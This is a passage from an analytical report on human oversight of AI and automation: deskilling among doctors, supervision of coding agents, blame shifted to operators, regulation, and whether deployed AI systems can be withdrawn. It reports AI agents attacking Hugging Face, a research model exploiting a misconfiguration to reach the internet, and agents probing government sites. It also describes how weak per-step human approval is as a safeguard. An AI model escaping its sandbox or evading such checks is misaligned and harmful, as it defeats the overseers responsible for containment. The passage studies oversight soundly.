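| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows for a fall to roughly 23 per cent or a rise to about 31 per cent.

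The two studies also differ in that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. Even a temporary loss would matter if a hospital's AI suddenly failed, because its staff would be in the same position as the Polish doctors.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, also found no decline. They put AI in half the examination rooms of one Japanese centre and compared 4,712 matched patients over three years. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomed the result but noted that the study team included developers of the AI system. A letter in the same journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), pointed out that the doctors working without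 AI had found more large adenomas, and had found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. It suggested that AI might distract doctors with trivial growths. The two patient groups may also have differed in ways the matching missed. If the letter is right, though, a steady overall detection rate could hide a decline in the detection of large adenomas and invasive cancers.

The later studies make a lasting loss of skill among trained doctors seem less likely than the Polish result alone did. None of them followed doctors who had learned with AI from the start, the kind of successors Bainbridge was worried about.

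### How people supervise coding agents

The operator's role has changed more for software developers than for most workers. A coding agent writes and runs programs for the user, and traditionally asks permission before doing anything that might cause damage. The best data on how people supervise these agents come from the companies that sell them.

Users rely less on manual approval as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of its agent, Claude Code, let it work without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. They also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of its stretches of work compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users monitor the agent actively and step in when needed.

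That may be right, but an interruption isn't necessarily a safety check. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32 per cent), and 17 per cent of the time they did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. In Anthropic's data from other companies' agents, people were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on highly complex ones.

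Having a person approve each step seems to be a weak safeguard. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of requests for permission. This proves little by itself, since most requests are probably harmless. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes, so they do object when the decision is substantial.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

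The testers caught only six commands that the automated check had let through. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, raising the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, so human approval added almost nothing. Real users might do better, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose. Anthropic was also testing its own product. Willison (2026), an independent developer commenting on the announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approval doesn't keep people safe but wants more independent confirmation of how well the new mode resists attacks.

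Anthropic made the automated check the default for most subscribers in August 2026, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. OpenAI has a similar reviewer for its own agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that sessions using this reviewer stop for human approval about 200 times less often. In their illustration, 10,000 actions would produce 720 requests to the user without the reviewer and three with it.

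People are also supervising more work at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that over 10 per cent of Codex users run three or more agents at the same time at some point each week. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) estimates that in May 2026 about a quarter of individual users delegated at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours. An AI system made those estimates, so they are approximate.

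The heaviest 1 per cent of users among OpenAI's staff regularly run more than 60 hours of agent work a day. In a ten-hour working day, they could give each hour of agent work at most ten minutes of attention. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that a growing number of heavy users feel mentally exhausted by supervising several fast-moving agents.

### Blame without control

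An operator may still be held responsible for a system she can barely influence. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such an operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator, however, protects the technology by absorbing the blame.

One of her cases is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. The operators shut off emergency cooling water because they thought the reactor had too much. The control room had no direct reading of the reactor's water level, and the reading the operators relied on was misleading. Managers had also left a known problem with clogged pipes unresolved for weeks. Newspapers nevertheless blamed human error.

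Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbus aircraft, which gave them little practice at flying by hand. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other aircraft but not on this one.

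In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software failed to recognise her, and Uber's system disabled the car's built-in automatic braking whenever the system was in control. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and that he might seek charges against the safety driver, who had been looking down. Prosecutors later decided not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

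The operators in all three cases did make mistakes. Elish chose the cases to illustrate her idea, so they can't show how often blame is misplaced, and she studied public perceptions of blame more than legal liability. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose software gave patients massive overdoses. Investigators had months to find the fault before the accidents became widely known, and the manufacturer was blamed. The Florida jury also put part of the blame for an Autopilot crash on Tesla, which it made pay a third of the compensation. But when only the operator is blamed, the company has less reason to fix the design.

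### How the law redefines the job

The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. The organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. These duties are among the high-risk rules that the European Commission has proposed to postpone.

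The Act's requirement that overseers have authority and support is valuable, because a manager who can't overrule the timetable isn't overseeing it. But the Act doesn't limit how many decisions one person may oversee or set a minimum share of faults she must catch. Even a well-trained manager with full authority would need 278 hours to check 100,000 bookings at ten seconds each, and knowing about automation bias may not stop her from trusting the system too much.

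Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes companies responsible for how their self-driving vehicles drive. A company must show that its vehicle can drive safely, much as a person must to get a driving licence. Some self-driving cars will have a "user-in-charge", who sits where she can take over. She generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, but she must take control when it gives her proper warning, and she keeps duties such as insuring it. When a car makes a journey without a user-in-charge, a company licensed as the operator, rather than a passenger, will be responsible for detecting problems and responding to them.

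The Act addresses Elish's concern more directly than the European rules do. A passenger who fails to notice a pedestrian won't be the obvious person to prosecute. It can also be a crime for the company to withhold safety information from regulators or falsify it. But the user-in-charge still faces Bainbridge's problem if she has to take over after an hour of reading, and the Act's protection depends on whether regulators allow her enough time to do so. The government has aimed to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027, so there is no record yet of how it works.

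### What remote staff do for driverless cars

Driverless taxis already rely on remote operators. When a Waymo car encounters something it can't interpret, such as an unusual lane closure, it can send a question to a worker, who looks at the camera images and answers it or suggests a route. Waymo says that the worker doesn't steer and that the car remains in control and can reject the suggestion. Some other companies use remote drivers, who steer and brake over a mobile network and so need a fast, reliable connection.

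Giving advice avoids part of the problem Bainbridge described. If the car can wait safely for an answer, the worker has time to understand the scene, and handling difficult cases all day keeps her in practice. But she may know less about the street than somebody standing on it, and the arrangement works only if the car detects that it needs help. It won't request help if it misreads a junction with high confidence.

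Remote assistance also depends on cars not all needing help at once. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. If every car needed help at the same moment and each answer took thirty seconds, the last car would wait more than twenty minutes.

A milder version of this happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but some asked for confirmation first. Waymo said the surge of requests slowed its responses and added to the congestion. The company's usual staffing was a poor guide to how well it could handle such a surge.

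### Has oversight weakened, or moved?

The pessimistic view is that companies keep a person in the process mainly to satisfy a rule or take the blame. She approves requests she hasn't read, supervises more systems than she can follow, and gradually loses the ability to do the work herself. Anthropic's testers fit this description, and the Polish doctors may too.

On an optimistic reading, approving every step was never a good use of people's time. Software can do the repetitive checking, while people judge plans, investigate unusual cases and decide when to stop the system. Both the users who rejected 39 per cent of plans and the remote assistants who help only with situations a car can't handle fit this reading. But the evidence that step-by-step approval fails is much stronger than the evidence that these newer roles succeed.

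An automated checker can make a hospital's patients much safer on ordinary days but less safe when the checker fails. Imagine that a manager used to catch 60 of every 100 scheduling faults by herself. The checker now catches 90 and she catches one of the other ten, for a total of 91. But if she has lost practice, she might catch only 20 when the checker is down. A threat model should include both rates, and the rate without the checker matters more when the checker is likely to fail at the same time as the scheduler, for instance because both run on the same AI model.

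The hospital could measure the first by planting faults, the method suggested earlier for testing auditors. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep its operator alert, because the operator would stop trusting it. The hospital could avoid this by planting faults only in what the manager sees and telling her afterwards, as airport security does when it inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images.

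To measure how well staff cope without the automation, a hospital could turn it off on randomly chosen days, with a backup team ready. Budzyń and colleagues call for similar randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors work with and without AI. Such trials should include people who have never done the job by hand. If they performed as well unaided as colleagues who trained without AI, and the total share of faults caught also rose, oversight would have shifted without weakening.

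Neither measurement would show whether the operator has real authority. To find out, the hospital would have to record how often she tried to overrule or stop the system, how soon her decisions took effect, and how often a superior reversed them. A manager who catches every fault but has to wait three days for permission to act does not have real authority.

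## Whether an AI system that others depend on can be withdrawn

A hospital manager with full authority to stop the scheduling system may still leave it running if stopping it would cancel next week's operations. A regulator who could order the hospital to stop it would face the same problem. If withdrawing a system that people have been using would do more harm than the system is doing, an overseer's threat to stop it is mostly not credible.

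### What makes stopping expensive

An AI system is easier to withdraw if a substitute is ready. Another supplier's software won't help a hospital this month if connecting it to the patient records takes until spring. Clerks who can still draw up a timetable by hand are often the quickest substitute. Contracts can make withdrawal more expensive, for example through a penalty for leaving early.

Money a hospital has already spent on an AI system shouldn't affect whether it withdraws the system, because it can't get that money back either way. But a hospital that borrowed to pay for the system, and counted on the savings to repay the loan, may not be able to afford to stop using it.

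Suppose the software maker needs 20 days to repair a fault that does $50,000 of harm to patients a day, or $1 million in all. Switching the system off prevents that harm but costs $200,000 a day in cancelled treatment unless something takes its place.

| Hospital's position | Cost of switching off | Less than the harm prevented? |
|---|---|---|
| No clerks and no second supplier | $4 million | No |
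| Clerks who can schedule 80 per cent of patients by hand | $0.8 million | Yes |
| The same clerks, but a $300,000 penalty for stopping | $1.1 million | No |
| No clerks, but a second supplier ready in four days | $0.8 million | Yes |

Even when switching the system off is worthwhile overall, the hospital may not do it, because it loses the income from cancelled treatment, while patients suffer the delays. Unless a court or regulator makes the hospital pay for those delays, leaving the system on is cheaper for the hospital in every row.

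### California takes Waymo off the freeways

California withdrew part of an AI service from public use in November 2026. Starting on 11 November, its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. The DMV said that cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

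The DMV had a simple way to enforce the restriction, because Waymo needs DMV permits to run driverless cars in California. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction applies to the company's permits for both deployment and driverless testing. It remains until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

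Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order does not apply. Safety problems had now halted its freeway rides in California twice in 2026, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

The cars kept working on city streets. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) put the service at more than half a million rides a week. Passengers who needed the freeway could take a taxi with a driver, and Waymo had offered freeway rides in only five of its operating areas. California therefore acted while few people depended on the freeway service, whereas by 1966 too many people depended on ordinary cars for any official to bar them from the same roads.

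The DMV didn't have to choose between tolerating the hazard and closing the whole service, because it could restrict one kind of road. A hospital could have the same option if it bought a scheduling system that let it turn off the ranking of cancer referrals and keep routine bookings running.

### OpenAI's pauses stopped research, not ChatGPT

OpenAI halted some of its work after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It first stopped running its most advanced models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model's successful attempts) for the latest models intended for release. Afterwards, the largest planned training run was still on hold, as were many smaller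 jobs that didn't yet meet the new security rules.

OpenAI said that meeting those rules had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no total. It did estimate that monitoring, a continuing expense, takes about 20 per cent as much computing as the monitored models use. At that rate, every 1,000 chips running monitored models would require roughly 200 more for monitoring.

In late September, OpenAI announced a second pause in training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model exploited a misconfiguration to gain limited internet access. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. It resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in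 completing tasks. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

OpenAI judged for itself when its safeguards were good enough. When training resumed, its frontier models no longer had internet access. But KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, said on 22 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

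The pauses show that a leading developer can stop expensive work for a week or two and survive. They show much less about withdrawing a system in use, because ChatGPT stayed online and no customer had built a business on an unfinished model. OpenAI bore the main risk, which was losing ground to its rivals. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman had discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with other developers. A coordinated pause would reduce that risk, but all the developers would have to agree to it.

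Even when an AI system can be shut off quickly, someone still has to give the order and accept these losses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, reports that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

### The Pentagon tries to drop Claude

To replace Claude, Anthropic's AI model, the US Defense Department would have to replace a working system. The department had signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025, but they later disagreed about how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department wouldn't use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose.

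In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Defense Department and similar agencies six months to phase them out. The Defense Department also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted what military contractors could do with Claude. The designation relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts.

The courts reached different results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). Her order still left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the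 department had enough grounds to treat Claude's continued integration into its systems as a security risk. That ruling supports restrictions on the use of Claude by the military itself and by contractors doing Pentagon work (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

Withdrawal was easier than the lawsuits suggest. The courts were deciding whether the government could impose the designation, not whether it could stop buying Claude. The six-month allowance is a better sign of dependence, though it shows only how long the president thought replacement might take. The department had alternatives because it had signed similar contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI in 2025.

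The case also suggests that easy withdrawal is not always good for oversight. Anthropic was trying to limit how its customer used AI, and a customer with three other suppliers has less reason to accept such limits. The same ease of replacement that helps a hospital stop using an unsafe system also helps a customer leave a developer whose safeguards it dislikes.

### When a service stops without warning

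An accidental outage shows what happens when people lose a service they depend on. On 20 October 2025, two automated processes at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, clashed and erased the internet address of an important database in Virginia. Other AWS services relied on that database, and full recovery took about fifteen hours. Ookla, which runs the outage tracker Downdetector, counted more than 17 million user reports of problems. CyberCube, a company that models cyber risk for insurers, estimated insured losses at $38 million to $581 million.

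Those estimates leave out losses that insurance doesn't cover, so they understate the total. An outage is also an imperfect proxy for a regulator's order. Nobody has time to prepare for an outage, which makes each hour more expensive, but most customers can wait a day for the service to return. After a permanent withdrawal, they would have to find a replacement.

| Case | What stopped | Who decided | How long | Main cost |
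|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Driverless freeway rides | DMV in California; Waymo elsewhere | Until Waymo fixes the problems, in California | Lost freeway rides and slower trips |
| OpenAI, August statement | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | OpenAI | Two weeks; largest run held for longer | Delayed research |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | OpenAI | Until 1 October, about a week after the announcement | Delayed research |
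| Defense Department | Military use of Claude | President and department | Six months allowed | Replacing Claude; lawsuits |
| AWS | Cloud services centred on Virginia | Nobody | About 15 hours | $38 million to $581 million in insured losses |

Nobody in these cases deliberately withdrew a system that many organisations had built their work around and couldn't replace. The successful stops are therefore weak evidence that a regulator could withdraw a scheduling system used by sixty hospitals. The AWS outage comes closest, but there the supplier was trying to restore the service as fast as it could.

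### Rules for suppliers that banks can't easily replace

Financial regulators have begun to prepare for such a loss. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts. Firms also need a tested plan for leaving any supplier that supports a critical function.

The registers help European supervisors identify suppliers that are critical to the whole sector. The supervisors consider how much disruption a supplier's failure would cause, how important its customers are, whether those customers use it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace. On 18 November 2025 they designated 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*.

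Supervisors can inspect a designated supplier and recommend changes. As a last resort, national authorities can make financial firms suspend or end their use of its service. This explicit power of withdrawal will be usable only if the firms' exit plans work, and a plan to move to another cloud is unreliable if nobody has tested the move.

The 2025 list included neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, but they are on the list as suppliers of cloud and other technology services. A bank that buys a model through one of those clouds gets some indirect protection, while a bank that buys directly from an undesignated developer has to rely on its own contract and exit plan. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) observed that some companies missing from the list arguably met the criteria, and that an outage on the day the list was published had shown how much depends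 on such suppliers. The outage, which lasted several hours, was at Cloudflare, an unlisted company that routes and protects internet traffic.

Britain's regime for critical third parties took effect in January 2025. The Treasury chooses which suppliers to designate, and the Bank of England and the financial regulators then oversee the services those suppliers provide to the financial sector. A year later the Treasury had not designated any, and a parliamentary committee urged it to designate major AI and cloud providers.

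### Many models, but shared chips, clouds and debts

Optimists can point out that AI models are easier to replace than power stations. Several companies sell models that accept ordinary written instructions, so a customer can often send the same request to another company's model. A hospital with its own computers could keep running its copy of an open-weight model even after the developer closed. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that freely available models were only months behind the most capable ones, so the loss of quality from switching to one might be tolerable.

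However, a replacement needs chips to run on. Siddiqui reports that in September 2026 OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it was short of computing capacity. Suppose three developers serve 50, 30 and 20 per cent of demand, and each is using 90 per cent of its capacity. If the largest has to stop, the other two can take on only about 11 per cent of its work. A single hospital could switch in an afternoon, but there wouldn't be enough capacity for all hospitals to switch at once.

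Competing models can also fail together. A Cloudflare outage in November 2025 disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude, so a customer who kept one as a backup for the other could have lost both. A backup that will work in such an outage needs different cloud and network suppliers as well as a different developer.

Open weights make it easy for a user to leave a supplier but almost impossible for a regulator to withdraw a dangerous model, because nobody can recall every copy. A regulator can order hospitals that it knows have the model to delete their copies, but it can't do the same for people it doesn't know about.

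Financing may be the hardest form of dependence to escape. In November 2025 Sam Altman put OpenAI's commitments to computing infrastructure at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. A developer has to make such payments out of revenue or new investment, even if an auditor finds a fault in its model. If a developer earned $40 billion a year and owed $30 billion of it to its chip and cloud suppliers, a three-month halt to its service would use up its whole margin, even if it had no other costs. A fourth month would leave it unable to pay. The suppliers may have borrowed against those payments, so an order to stop one model could threaten companies that had no part in the fault and give them a reason to lobby against the order.

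Much of that investment could keep its value if a single model were withdrawn, because a data centre can run a rival's model instead. Competition therefore helps when one developer's system is at fault and its rivals have the capacity to take over its work. It would help little if all the leading models shared the fault, because the chips would have nothing safe to run and every developer would be short of revenue at once.
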